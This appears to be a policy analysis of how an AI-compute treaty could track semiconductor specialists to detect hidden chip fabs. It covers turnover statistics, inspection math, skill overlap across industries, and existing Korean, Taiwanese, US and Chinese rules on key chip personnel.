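A growing company has far more arrivals than departures. TSMC began 2025 with 83,825 permanent employees, hired 9,225 people and ended the year with 90,557, so about 2,500 must have left. At the same rates, a list of 10,000 people would have about 1,100 arrivals and 300 departures a year. Many of the arrivals would be beginners. If the treaty covered only people with at least two years' experience, these beginners would join the list later, after the period when they are most likely to quit.

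People also change roles without changing employers. TSMC filled 64.3 percent of its vacancies through internal transfers in 2025. A lithography engineer who moved to a training department would disappear from a list based on current tasks, but the company's turnover figure would not include the move. The state should have to report such moves in the same way as departures.

Recording a change takes little work, but checking where someone went takes more. The estimates here assume that an inspector needs five working days to confirm a leaver's new job and can spend 200 days a year on such cases. At 5 percent turnover, one or two inspectors could check every leaver on the narrow list. The middle list would need about 13 inspectors, and the broad list would need 125 for this task alone.

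### Why a longer list can make a diversion harder to find

Suppose a state secretly moves 100 people from a list of 10,000 to a hidden fab. Suppose also that the verifier checks names from the list at random and always recognizes anyone who works at the hidden fab. Each check then has a 1 in 100 chance of finding one of them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent, so the verifier has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one person.

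On a list of 100,000, the same 100 people are only 1 in 1,000. The chance of catching at least one with 300 checks falls to 26 percent, and the verifier would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95 percent. In general, if d of the N people on a list work at the hidden fab, and a check recognizes such a person with probability q, then the chance of catching at least one with n checks is approximately:

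1 − (1 − q × d / N)^n

| List size (N) | Listed people at the hidden fab (d) | Chance of recognizing one (q) | Chance that 300 checks catch at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 100% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 400 | 100% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 20% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 20% | 6% |

The third row corrects a bias in the comparison. A broad list covers more occupations, so it would probably include more of the hidden fab's staff. If the state sent 400 engineers and only 100 were in the five roles, the middle list would contain those 100 and the broad list would contain all 400. The broad list would still do worse, but by less than in the simple calculation.

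Assuming that a check always identifies the right person overstates the verifier's chances. A specialist could stay on a declared company's payroll, spend three days a week at the hidden site and return for an interview if inspectors gave a day's notice. Someone who had officially left could have a real contract with a front company, an office and colleagues who confirmed the story. If inspectors detected such a cover in only one check in five, the chance of success on the list of 10,000 would fall from 95 to 45 percent, and the verifier would need about 1,500 checks to get back to 95 percent.

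Even the lower figures may be too optimistic, because the formula treats the checks as independent. If the state gives all 100 people the same well-prepared story, inspectors who believe it once will probably believe it every time. More interviews would then add little. Inspectors would do better to vary their methods, for example by visiting workplaces unannounced or comparing tax records with entry logs.

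More checks also mean more false alarms. If 1 percent of innocent people give answers that look suspicious, 300 checks produce about 3 false alarms and 3,000 produce about 30. Each could embarrass a government and harm an innocent person.

The verifier can do much better by checking leavers separately. On a list of 10,000 with 5 percent turnover, 500 people leave for ordinary reasons. If the state's 100 recruits also resign, they make up 1 in 6 of the year's 600 leavers, so 17 random checks of leavers give a 95 percent chance of selecting at least one recruit. On a list of 100,000, about 150 checks would be enough.

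A state that knew verifiers were checking people who left would keep its recruits on the payroll so they never appeared as leavers. Verifiers would still need to check current staff at random to make that risky. A sensible verifier might check every leaver in the most important roles and spend the rest of its time on unannounced visits to people supposedly still at work.

Watching only the total number of departures would not be enough. On a list of 10,000 people, the fall in TSMC's turnover from 3.5 to 2.9 percent would mean 60 fewer departures, and the difference between its 2021 and 2025 rates would mean a difference of 390. An extra 100 resignations could therefore be mistaken for the effect of a bad year in the labor market.

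### When a leaver can come off the list

Five years is a convenient period for keeping leavers on the list, but Choi won the Foxconn contract 17 years after he left Samsung. Keeping all leavers for 17 years would add 8,500 names to a list of 10,000 with 5 percent annual turnover.

Extending the period for only the most senior people would add far fewer names. At that turnover, about 45 of the 900 people on the narrow list would leave each year. If the middle list already included them, keeping them on it for 15 years after they left instead of five would add 450 names. The verifier could contact most former staff once a year and drop them after five years, but keep former integration leads and senior managers for 15.

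Keeping retirees on the list would also add few names. Only 6.5 percent of TSMC's permanent employees are over 50, which would be 650 people on a list of 10,000 with the same age distribution. If those 650 retired evenly over the next 14 years, about 46 would retire each year, and keeping each of them listed for 15 years would eventually add about 700 names. The number would be higher if specialists are older than the average employee. SMIC has only 29 research staff aged 50 or over, so it will have few retirees to report for some time. The separate declaration for people who retired before the treaty began could draw on old payroll and pension records.

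A leaver's next employer may also have to report them. The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's Employee Turnover Rate Soared to 17.6% in 2021* reports that TSMC wrote to ASML and other key partners that year asking them not to hire its employees. An engineer who moves from a fab to an equipment maker still has useful skills and may gain access to other companies' fabs. Both employers should report the person under the same code, so that the verifier sees a transfer instead of an unexplained departure and arrival.

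### Update intervals, contractors and staff abroad

With annual reports, an engineer could leave in February, help to start up a hidden fab and return by December without appearing to have moved. That length of time is realistic, since Multiplex's engineers were away for similar periods during process transfers. Quarterly reports would shorten the gap to three months and spread out the verifier's work, since 500 departures a year would arrive about 125 at a time. To detect shorter absences, the treaty could require companies to record the dates of every departure and of any absence longer than 30 days, and let inspectors compare these dates with entry logs.

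Company headcounts leave out most contractors, including field-service engineers. TSMC reports 930 temporary employees, but these are people on fixed-term contracts with TSMC itself. The treaty could require the fab to report anyone who entered its cleanroom on more than, say, 30 days in a year, and require the equipment maker to report where it sent its staff. If the equipment maker listed 40 engineers at a site and the fab listed only 34 of them, the verifier would know which 6 to ask about.

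Staff who work abroad could be declared twice or not at all. TSMC has 12,350 permanent employees outside Taiwan, including 5,290 in North America, and its Taiwan fabs employ 1,928 foreigners. Together with the company's count of employees by nationality, these figures imply that roughly 3,800 of its Taiwanese staff work abroad. If each government reported only its own citizens working at home, those staff would be missing from every declaration.

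It would be simpler for each government to report everyone who works on its territory, whatever their nationality, and for each company to report all its staff worldwide. Many people would then appear in two reports, so each person would need a single code used in both. Without one, a government could explain a missing engineer by pointing to someone with a similar name and job at a fab in Arizona. Negotiators would also have to settle who reports for Taiwan, which most governments do not recognize as a state but where more leading-edge specialists work than anywhere else.

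## Evidence on the same skills in older fabs and other industries

A list that covers only leading-edge sites gives little warning if a state can fill the same jobs from elsewhere. Tens of thousands of engineers work in older fabs, and many more people work in industries that coat surfaces in a vacuum, print fine patterns or repair precision machines. The amount of warning depends on how many of them could work in a hidden fab, and how soon they could start.

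### Japan's jump from 40 to 2 nanometers

Japan has been running something like a test of this since 2022, when the government and eight large companies invested in a new chipmaker, Rapidus. *Japan's ambitious semiconductor plan* (Thorbecke) reports that Japan could then make logic chips (processors rather than memory) no finer than 40 nanometers. Rapidus aimed to mass-produce 2-nanometer chips by 2027.

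Reuters' *Rapidus hunts for engineers to help Japan regain faded chip glory* (2023) reports that Rapidus's staff of about 250 included industry veterans and Japanese engineers returning from jobs abroad. According to DIGITIMES, Rapidus also looked for people who had developed chips at large Japanese companies between the 1990s and the early 2000s. The most advanced processes of those years were coarser than 40 nanometers.

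IBM supplied the 2-nanometer technology and taught Rapidus's recruits to use it. Seven engineers went to IBM's laboratory in New York state in April 2023, and Rapidus planned to raise the number to 200, with half working on production processes (The Asia Business Daily's *"Samsung, Step Aside"... 100 Nippon Rapids Employees Dispatched to IBM Lab*). The pilot line in Hokkaido started in April 2025. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) dates the first 2-nanometer prototype to July 2025, which was 27 months after the first engineers reached IBM.

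Rapidus is taking longer to make working memory cells. Every processor contains SRAM, a fast memory whose cells pack several transistors into as little space as the process allows. In November 2026, 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Rapidus could not yet make usable SRAM and was at least months behind. Its individual transistors do work, according to Shilov's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026). The company still plans to start mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). Its chips for AI data centers will come in fiscal 2028 or later, a delay it blames on customers' growing demands (Faisal, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, 2026).

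SRAM cells fail when any of many steps drifts slightly, and integration engineers and yield analysts deal with this kind of fault. Rapidus's experience therefore fits the view that veterans of older processes can relearn single steps faster than they can make all the steps work together. The comparison is loose because a hidden fab could aim for a much easier process than 2 nanometers, but would have no partner like IBM to teach its staff and might not have the 2 trillion yen (about $13 billion) of public money that Rapidus has received.

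### What skills-overlap studies measure

Workforce planners typically find people who could change occupations by comparing scores from O*NET, a US government database that rates the knowledge, skills and abilities each occupation requires. The data company Lightcast turns the scores for any two occupations into a compatibility index from 0 to 100. Orlando Economic Partnership's *Semiconductor Manufacturing in Orlando* (2023) matched 14 local job postings to official occupations and looked for other occupations compatible with them. Warehouse laborers scored 92 and baristas 91 for compatibility with semiconductor processing technicians, who mostly operate machines.

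Those scores depend heavily on general abilities such as near vision and control of the hands. Laborers need a chemistry level of only 8 out of 100 and the technicians need 44, yet the overall score is still above 90. The method is too coarse to be useful for engineers. It rates an "Advanced Packaging Metrology/Test Process Engineer" as a 99 percent match for an industrial engineer, an occupation that also includes people who plan warehouses. The study also excludes better-paid occupations, because it was designed to find moves that benefit workers. This leaves out photonics and nanotechnology technicians, who might be among the likeliest recruits for a fab. The results are a fair reason to leave operators off a key-personnel list, but they can't show who could replace an integration engineer.

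*Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, examines job postings from 31 employers, covering 85 occupations. Skills such as electronics manufacturing and micro-manufacturing appear in these postings many times more often than in jobs overall. This suggests that specialized skills matter, although an employer may ask for a skill that a newcomer could learn in a month.

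McKinsey's *How semiconductor companies can fill the expanding talent gap* cites a survey in which only 36 percent of people who quit jobs at industrial companies between April 2020 and April 2022 took another job in the same industry. The survey covers much more than chipmaking, and those were unusual years for the job market. But if chip engineers behave at all similarly, a move from a fab to a battery plant is ordinary, and a verifier should not treat it as a warning sign.

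### How far each role carries over

For lithography engineers, physics gives a fairly clear dividing line. The finest lines a machine can print in one exposure have a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of about:

half-pitch = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k is about 0.3 in good production. Immersion machines use light of 193 nanometers and an aperture of 1.35, which gives 43 nanometers. Most EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometers and an aperture of 0.33, which gives 12 nanometers. Logic processes labeled 28 nanometers and older mostly stay above the immersion limit, though the label is a marketing name, not a measured width. From about the 20-nanometer process down, a fab has to use EUV or pattern its finest layers in several passes.

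An engineer from a 28-nanometer fab already knows the immersion machine, its focus and alignment, and the light-sensitive coatings, but lacks experience keeping several passes aligned to within a few nanometers. EUV is a bigger change. The machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each photon also carries about 14 times as much energy, so the same dose contains far fewer photons, and random gaps in the pattern become a serious cause of defects. ASML (2020) says it takes 18 months to train a novice to work independently as an EUV engineer. That figure is for the machine, and a fab's own lithography engineers must also learn the process, although those with immersion experience start well ahead of a novice.

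Process integration skills carry over least. Power chips and displays need far fewer patterned layers than processors, so their integration engineers have rarely had to trace a fault through hundreds of steps. Engineers from DRAM fabs are the best outside candidates, because DRAM process sequences are long and also build fine layers in several passes. These engineers would still have to learn how logic transistors and their many layers of wiring behave.

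Display and chip yield analysts can use the same statistical methods, but they look for different faults. A 50-nanometer particle that can ruin a processor is harmless on a display with lines 2,000 nanometers wide. Display makers can also repair some faults with a laser. Memory analysts' skills are closer to what a processor fab needs, because they already find faults by mapping which cells fail, and fabs often use SRAM arrays in the same way to debug a new logic process.

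Field service is the easiest role to enter from outside. Cherney, reporting for Reuters on ASML's training academy in Phoenix, writes that simple maintenance takes three to six months to learn and complex repairs can take longer. ASML especially likes to hire people who maintained fighter jets in the US military. At ASML, though, each support engineer works on one of three product lines: EUV, deep ultraviolet (which includes immersion) or measurement systems. ASML's *Become a customer support engineer* lists more than 6,000 support engineers for more than 4,000 machines.

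The operators of a hidden fab without EUV would want deep-ultraviolet engineers, many of whom work in older fabs. A declaration limited to leading-edge sites would omit those engineers. A treaty could instead define field-service engineers by the machines they are qualified to repair, using the training centers' records. The Phoenix academy can train more than 1,000 people a year on all three product lines, and chipmakers can pay to send their own staff, so its records would also cover some of the fabs' equipment engineers.

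The same records would identify the instructors. ASML's center in Taiwan opened with 14 trainers and expected to produce 360 EUV engineers a year, or about 26 per trainer. A secret project would probably train fewer per instructor, since it might lack spare machines to practice on, but one instructor could still be more useful to it than several good repairers. There are few enough instructors that listing them would take almost no effort.

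Fab managers can come from almost anywhere in the industry. The chairman of Rapidus, Tetsuro Higashi, used to run the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, and Rapidus's other leaders include executives from Japan's 1980s chip industry. These leaders may be less able than current engineers to tell which technical approach will fail, but they can ask an integration engineer.

### Industries next to chipmaking

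The table compares nine possible sources of staff by the machines and feature sizes each industry uses. It shows who would start with an advantage, but not how long they would need to learn the work, because it does not draw on records of people who changed jobs.

| Source | What carries over | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Older logic fabs | The whole sequence of steps, immersion lithography, defect analysis | Layers built in several passes, EUV |
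| Memory | Fine layers built in several passes, deep etching, mapping of faulty cells | Logic transistors, complex wiring |
| Power chips | Implantation, high-temperature steps, cleanroom habits | Fine patterns, long sequences |
| Flat-panel displays | Thin films, coarse lithography, yield statistics | Features 50 or more times finer |
| Solar cells | Deposition, automated production | Nearly all lithography and integration |
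| Hard-disk heads | Fine lithography, thin films and measurement on wafers | Transistors, long sequences |
| Photomasks | Electron-beam patterning, mask inspection and repair | Everything that happens to the wafer |
| Precision optics | Lenses and mirrors for lithography machines | Running a fab |
| Vacuum equipment | Pumps, leaks, plasma sources, repair of etch and deposition machines | How a repair affects the chips |

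Engineers who make hard-disk heads are easy to overlook. They pattern very small magnetic structures on wafers, so a lithography or thin-film specialist from this industry would find much of a chip fab familiar. Only a few companies make the heads, so asking them for staff numbers would take little effort.

The display industry looks like a larger source of these skills because many of its older plants are closing. Chipmakers have been buying the plants, but mainly for the buildings. *Display makers exit old LCD plants as chipmakers hunt cleanrooms* (Kuo and Chen) reports that the panel maker Innolux planned to clear people and equipment out of two plants during 2026. According to DIGITIMES, TSMC paid $537.6 million for another Innolux plant, mainly to expand advanced packaging. A state could convert a closed display plant in the same way, so verifiers have more reason to track the cleanroom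 than to track everyone who worked there.

### Could an older process make AI chips worth hiding?

Fabs have already made capable AI chips with older processes, so a hidden fab could be useful without being at the leading edge. This is a reason for a treaty to cover people who have the relevant skills but work outside leading-edge fabs. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, used a 12-nanometer process, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s. A V100 performs up to 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with about 990 trillion for an H100. Matching one H100 takes about eight V100s on paper, and more in practice because the work has to be divided among more chips. Eight V100s also use about 3.4 times as much power as one H100.

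The two chips are almost the same size, so a wafer again yields about 27 working chips at the lower defect density and about one at the higher. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100s with a 10-megawatt data center. The next table combines these figures for a hidden fab that makes a copy of the V100.

| Computing power, in H100s | Chips needed | Wafers at 0.1 defects per cm² | Wafers at 0.5 defects per cm² | Data-center power |
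|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 130 | 5 | 130 | 0.05 MW |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 3,000 | 80,000 | 34 MW |
| 100,000 | 800,000 | 30,000 | 800,000 | 340 MW |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires registration at the size in the first row, which a 12-nanometer fab could reach with five good wafers. A fab processing 1,000 wafers a month could make the equivalent of 10,000 H100s in three months at the lower defect density, but would need more than six years at the higher density. Making enough chips to rival the largest cluster would take two and a half years, even with good yields.

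Power consumption is a further problem for the state. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for finding data centers above 10 megawatts and less so below that. A hidden 10-megawatt site filled with V100 copies would match only about 2,900 H100s. An older process therefore makes the data center harder to hide, even though the fab is easier to build. This route is unattractive for frontier training for now, but if the computing power needed for a dangerous system halved every year, three years would be enough to offset an eightfold handicap.

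Some engineers think older processes can do much better. Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, argues that 14-nanometer logic bonded directly to 18-nanometer DRAM could match Nvidia's 4-nanometer chips, according to Geopolitechs and TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM* (2025). The design is meant to save time and energy in moving data between processor and memory. Tom's Hardware found no evidence that such a chip exists or that China could build one with the technology available to it. Wei's industry would benefit if people believed him, but he has also called some of China's official chip targets unachievable. If he is right, a personnel list that starts at 7 nanometers would miss the most important people.

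### Where to draw the line between processes

The meaning of "leading-edge" changes over time, which is a problem for a treaty that covers people with "leading-edge" experience. An engineer who worked on a 90-nanometer process in 2004 was at the leading edge, but that process is now of little use for AI chips. An engineer who worked on a 14-nanometer process in 2022 was well behind the leading edge, but could help make a chip better than a V100.

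A fixed technical test would work better. The treaty could cover anyone who had spent at least two years in a declarable role on a process that used EUV or built its finest layers in several passes. For logic chips, the cutoff would be about 20 nanometers. This would include the 12- and 14-nanometer processes and exclude most car and appliance chips, as well as power chips, displays and solar cells. Inspectors could check a claim against the fab's process records without relying on the company's name for the process.

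The line would cover many memory engineers, because modern DRAM fabs also build fine layers in several passes. If this made the list too long, drafters could name only the lithography and integration engineers at those fabs. The line would also miss a hidden fab that used a 28-nanometer process. Google's first AI chip, in use from 2015, was made with such a process, but it could only run trained systems, not train them. For now, staff numbers from 28-nanometer fabs would probably be enough.

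The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves the equivalent choice for factories to an annex. It would monitor sites "producing or potentially producing AI chips", and "potentially" could include a 12-nanometer fab that has only made car chips. If such a fab closed or changed its product, monitoring could end after an orderly shutdown. Its engineers would keep their skills, so their entries should stay on the list for as long as those of other departing staff.

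### Four rules tested on one engineer

Suppose a lithography engineer works at a fab that makes automotive chips on a 40-nanometer process. From 2014 to 2018 she worked for another company on a 14-nanometer process that built its finest layers in several passes. Her current job keeps her in practice on immersion machines, so a hidden fab without EUV might prefer her to someone who has only used EUV. The table shows what would happen under each of four rules if she secretly joined such a fab.

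| Rule | What the verifier knows beforehand | What it sees when she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude people at older fabs | Nothing | Nothing |
| Report only numbers by employer | Her fab has 40 lithography engineers | One departure, or none if the fab reports only its total and replaces her |
| List people with past advanced experience | Her code, work history and current employer | A listed specialist whose next job the state must explain |
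| Report moves to an advanced site | Nothing | Nothing, because the state does not admit that the site exists |

Excluding people like her puts no burden on industry, but it leaves a sizable gap. A list of 10,000 people with 5 percent annual turnover loses 5,000 in ten years. At McKinsey's rate of 36 percent, about 1,800 of them would still be in the industry, and about 480 of those would be lithography engineers if their share matched the earlier staffing estimate. A country with a tenth of these engineers would have 48, which might be enough for a small hidden fab. Some would still be listed because they had moved to other leading-edge fabs, but the lower line at 20 nanometers would add others.

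Staff numbers reported by employer are more useful for detecting the departure of a group than of one person, provided that the fab reports departures as well as total staff. At a fab with 40 lithography engineers and 5 percent turnover, about two leave in a typical year. If departures are independent, the chance of eight or more leaving is about 1 in 900, so eight departures would justify asking why. The state could avoid such questions by taking one engineer from each of eight fabs, but engineers who hadn't worked together would probably learn more slowly as a team.

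Only the rule based on experience would flag her individually. That rule need not take much time to apply. If 90,000 engineers in other fabs each spent ten minutes answering a question about their past work, the total would be 15,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's working time. The greater burden would fall on the people listed, since an employer might prefer to hire somebody whose departure would not have to be explained to an inspector. Coded entries would reduce that risk, though her own employer would still know she was listed.

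The period covered matters as much as the rule. A list limited to the past ten years would drop her in 2028. The career of Kazunari Ishimaru, now at Rapidus, shows why that may be too soon. According to a biography published by the industry association SEMI, he led Toshiba's side of a project with IBM to develop 32- to 20-nanometer processes and returned to Japan in 2010. Rapidus was founded 12 years later. Unless his later work also counted as advanced, a ten-year rule would have dropped him before it could hire him. A 15-year rule for former project leaders would still have covered him when Rapidus began.

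Requiring reports of moves to advanced sites would not reveal a hidden fab, but it would keep the experience list up to date. An engineer from a power-chip or display plant would not have to report anything until taking a declarable job at an advanced fab, and would join the list after two years there. People who stayed in solar cells or displays would never have to report. The main exceptions outside the fabs would be engineers and instructors qualified on immersion and EUV machines, because their skills are useful to a hidden fab wherever they work.

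## Laws that already single out chip specialists

A treaty that listed engineers by past experience would depart from most existing law. Governments already regulate chip specialists, but they usually identify them by their current work, who pays for it, or how much a company or ministry values them. Most of these rules are meant to keep knowledge inside a country or away from a rival, while a personnel declaration would disclose to a rival which people have that knowledge.

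| Rule | Whom it covers | Who chooses them | Number of people | After they leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on work at Chinese fabs | "US persons" who authorize, deliver or service certain items | Nobody, since it applies to anyone who does the work | No register | Applies again if they do the same work for a Chinese employer |
| South Korean designation | People and positions that handle strategic technology | The trade minister, at the employer's request | No published figure | A contract can limit moves overseas and require news of the next job |
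| Taiwanese travel approval | People doing publicly funded work on core technologies | The agencies that fund the work | No published figure | Normally covers them for three more years |
| Shanghai STAR Market disclosure | "Core technical personnel" | The company | Four at SMIC | The company announces the departure |
| Chinese travel approval | AI and chip staff whom officials consider strategic | Government agencies | Unknown | Unknown |
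| Chinese exit ban | Citizens who break technology-export rules | Central government departments | Unknown | Does not depend on the person's job |

### The American rule on work at Chinese fabs

American export law has the most detailed task-by-task definition of chip work. *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in the eCFR, the government's online text, requires a license for three activities connected with advanced Chinese fabs: authorizing the shipment of certain items, delivering them, and servicing them, which includes installation, maintenance and repair. For logic chips, "advanced" means 16/14 nanometers or finer, or any process whose transistors rise above the silicon surface.

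US export rules do not otherwise control the items, which include some foreign-made machines, but American law can still apply to an American who repairs one. *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022), from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), explains that "US persons" include citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States.

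The government leaves out people who do clerical work, such as arranging shipments and preparing financial documents, and people who only carry out someone else's decision to approve a shipment. Individuals are also exempt if they work for a company based in the United States or in certain listed countries, mostly allies, unless the company has a Chinese majority owner. An American company still needs a license for the work, because the company is a US person too. The table applies these rules to six kinds of work.

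| Work by an American at an advanced Chinese fab | Would the person need a license? |
|---|---|
| Repairs a foreign-made etching machine for the Chinese company that owns the fab | Yes |
| Approves the delivery of such a machine for the same company | Yes |
| Books the shipment after a colleague has approved it | No |
| Repairs a lithography machine as an employee of ASML | No |
| Uses wafer data to find out why yield has fallen, for the Chinese company | Probably not |
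| Packages the finished chips for the Chinese company | Usually not |

It is unclear whether the rule covers yield work, because it excludes activities "not directly related" to supplying or servicing specific items. Engineers who only interpret data or who make hundreds of process steps work together seem to fall outside the rule. But export law treats technology as an item, so an American who handed over a controlled recipe might need a license. The rule therefore covers field service well, but it might cover yield analysts and process-integration engineers only when they transfer controlled technology. A treaty that copied it would largely miss two of the roles that would be hardest to fill with beginners at a hidden fab.

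Packaging is another gap. The government excludes assembly, testing and packaging unless they change the chip's technology level. That exclusion may suit a rule about the processes used to make circuits, but a treaty on AI chips would need to cover packaging engineers.

The rule doesn't rely on a list of people. Companies and individuals have to recognize that they need a license and apply for one, and the government normally refuses applications involving advanced Chinese fabs. Officials may not learn about an American who repairs machines in Chengdu without applying, and they never find out how many people have the skills. Past work also doesn't affect whether someone needs a license, so an American who repaired etching machines for 20 years doesn't need one to take an office job at a Chinese fab.

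In its guidance on foreign nationals, BIS explains that someone who lawfully received a technology before the 2022 controls needs no new license for it, because they still have the knowledge. They need a new license only for different technology. The same reasoning supports defining treaty roles partly by experience.

The older part of the same regulation is much broader. It forbids Americans from supporting, without a license, nuclear weapons, missiles, or chemical and biological weapons in specified places. Support includes any employment they know may help, so an accountant could break the rule. A treaty could combine the two approaches by banning all knowing help to an undeclared fab while requiring states to declare only a few roles. The list could then omit accountants, guards and cleanroom builders without making it legal for them to knowingly help such a fab.

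### South Korea's designated specialists

South Korea's *Act on Special Measures for Strengthening the Competitiveness* (2022), which covers high-tech strategic industries, allows the government to designate chip engineers as protected specialists. The trade minister first designates "strategic technologies", which include semiconductors, displays, batteries and robots, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *先端技術、国家核心技術及び戦略技術関連制度の比較* (2026). A company that holds one of these technologies can then ask the minister to designate the "positions and specialized personnel" that handle it.

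A committee chaired by the prime minister considers each request before the minister decides. The committee includes the director of the National Intelligence Service, according to the *Enforcement Decree of the Act on Special Measures* (2022). Once the minister has designated an employee, the company may offer a contract that restricts moves to similar businesses overseas for a set period. The contract can also require the employee to report a new job after "retirement", which in this translation probably covers leaving at any age. In return, the government must prepare measures to encourage designated specialists to stay and build their careers in South Korea, and it may pay part of the cost.

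The company can also ask for a specialist's record of travel in and out of the country if the specialist consents, if there is serious concern that technology will leak abroad, or in other cases set by decree. The trade ministry gets the record from the justice ministry, which must normally provide it. Such records might have prompted questions about the Samsung engineers who went to work for CXMT. They would be much less useful for finding a hidden fab in the specialist's own country, because the specialist would not need to cross a border to work there.

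Designating positions could help a verifier more than the travel records could. If a state declares "lead integration engineer, etch section" as a position, each new holder joins the list automatically, and a position left empty for six months is easy to notice. A list of people alone would show only that one engineer had left and another had arrived. Listing both positions and people works best, since a company could fill the position on paper with someone who can't do the job.

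Designation under the Act begins with a request from the company. That makes sense when the company is the likely victim of a theft, because it knows which employees hold its secrets and wants to protect them. But a company that was helping its government staff a hidden fab would not make the request. A compute treaty would therefore have to require companies to report everyone who met the definition, and let inspectors check for omissions.

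In South Korea, even honest companies disliked the idea of a government list of their engineers. KED Global's *S. Korea to track engineers' travel to control tech leaks* (2022) describes the trade ministry's plan for a roster of engineers in 12 sectors, including foreigners employed in the country. Companies had first asked for restrictions on key staff, according to a ministry official, but they were reluctant to give the government the names. Large companies treat lists of their best engineers as trade secrets, and many keep engineers from learning who works in other departments. The companies feared that competitors would obtain the roster while the ministry was building it.

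One engineer asked whether the government was treating engineers as potential criminals, and a lawyer warned that the monitoring might deter foreign recruits, who would have to be told about it. Companies also needed each engineer's consent to share personal information. Foreign employers have reason to study these rules too. *日本人が韓国企業から日本企業に転職する際の産業技術保護法／国家先端戦略産業法上の争点に関する事例の検討* (2023), commissioned by JETRO, Japan's trade-promotion agency, examines the case of a Japanese chip engineer who leaves a Korean company for a Japanese one.

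These objections arose when a government wanted the names for its own use. Sharing the names with an international body would be harder still. South Korea could offer some information without naming anybody. The decree requires annual statistics on the workforce, facilities and equipment of strategic industries. If officials broke down the workforce figures by role, a verifier could compare them with the number of machines in declared fabs and get part of the baseline it needs.

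### Taiwan's approval for travel to mainland China

Since amending its law on relations with mainland China in 2022, Taiwan has required people who work on "national core key technologies" with government funding above a set level to get approval before travelling to the mainland. The interior ministry decides each case together with security, justice and mainland-affairs officials. The requirement normally continues for three years after the person leaves the work, and violators can be fined NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly $60,000 to $300,000).

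The government's list of core technologies includes chipmaking at 14 nanometers and finer, the gases, chemicals and equipment needed for it, and some advanced packaging, which the American rules exclude. This is close to the range that a compute treaty would need. But the funding test leaves out many of the people who matter most. A researcher in a publicly funded laboratory may need approval, while an engineer who develops TSMC's newest process with the company's own money generally does not. A government may reasonably give priority to protecting research that it paid for, but a hidden fab could use either person.

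The three-year period is a useful precedent for government regulation of specialists after they leave the job. Three years may be enough for Taiwan, which wants to protect a commercial and military lead, but some recruits in earlier cases stayed useful for far longer.

DIGITIMES's *From free flow to tight control* (2026) reports that the Investigation Bureau of Taiwan's justice ministry is also investigating 17 companies accused of recruiting technology workers illegally. Investigators may learn the names of people whom no official had thought to list, including those who refused an offer. A treaty could provide for states to share these names when investigators find signs of recruitment for an undeclared fab.

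### China's public lists of core technical personnel

Many chip companies in China already give investors a short list of key people. Companies on the STAR Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's board for technology firms, must name their "core technical personnel". Guidance the exchange issued in 2019 suggests naming the heads of technology and research, the main members of the research department, the inventors of important patents and the people who drafted important technical standards. Each company chooses whom to name based on their contributions and must explain its choice in the prospectus.

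The list exists because a technology company may lose much of its value if these people leave. To join the board, a company has to show that its core technical team has been stable for two years. Core technical personnel may not sell their pre-listing shares for 12 months after the listing, or for six months after they leave the company. These limits give core technical personnel a reason to stay but do not prevent them from resigning.

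SMIC's annual report lists only four core technicians, including Liang Mong-song, or about one in 600 of its research staff and one in 5,000 of its employees. When the research vice-president Wu Jingang, who was on an earlier list, resigned in July 2021, SMIC announced it to investors. The announcement was public, so a foreign government could have learned which specialist to ask about without any treaty.

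The requirement to report a named person's departure promptly is worth copying, but the selection of people is far too narrow. A hidden fab could take several hundred engineers from SMIC without taking any of the four named people, who are so prominent that their absence would attract attention anyway. The rule also doesn't cover companies that have no shares on the board, such as Huawei. A longer list under the same definition would still lean toward inventors and research managers, so it would probably miss the equipment engineers who keep old etching machines working.

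However, the requirement to explain the choice could improve other kinds of list. A treaty could let a company leave out an engineer whose title matched a declarable role, provided that a manager recorded the reason and signed it. Inspectors who later found that engineer at an undeclared site would know which manager had approved the exclusion.

### China's exit rules

China has also made it easier for officials to keep specialists in the country. Premier Li Qiang signed the new rules in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), and they took effect on September 15. Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows central departments, including the commerce ministry, to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way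 that may endanger industrial or technological security.

The article sets no time limit for the technology ban, while its exit bans for border offenses and for crimes abroad that endanger national security last six months to three years. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, except where this might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Mark Jia, a Georgetown law professor quoted in AsiaOne's *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026), thinks China defines national security so broadly that people could easily lose these protections. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, expects that outsiders will not learn how China uses the power until cases appear, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

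China's State Council Order No. 841 does not create a list of specialists or require companies to name them. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explain that the order sets up no general system of exit approval and that officials may not ban people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. But they advise companies to review the travel of core technical staff, and to check what employees know before they join a competitor overseas. They focus particularly on researchers in integrated circuits and AI, and warn that even a conversation might count as a transfer of controlled technology. Companies that follow this advice will have to decide who their core staff are.

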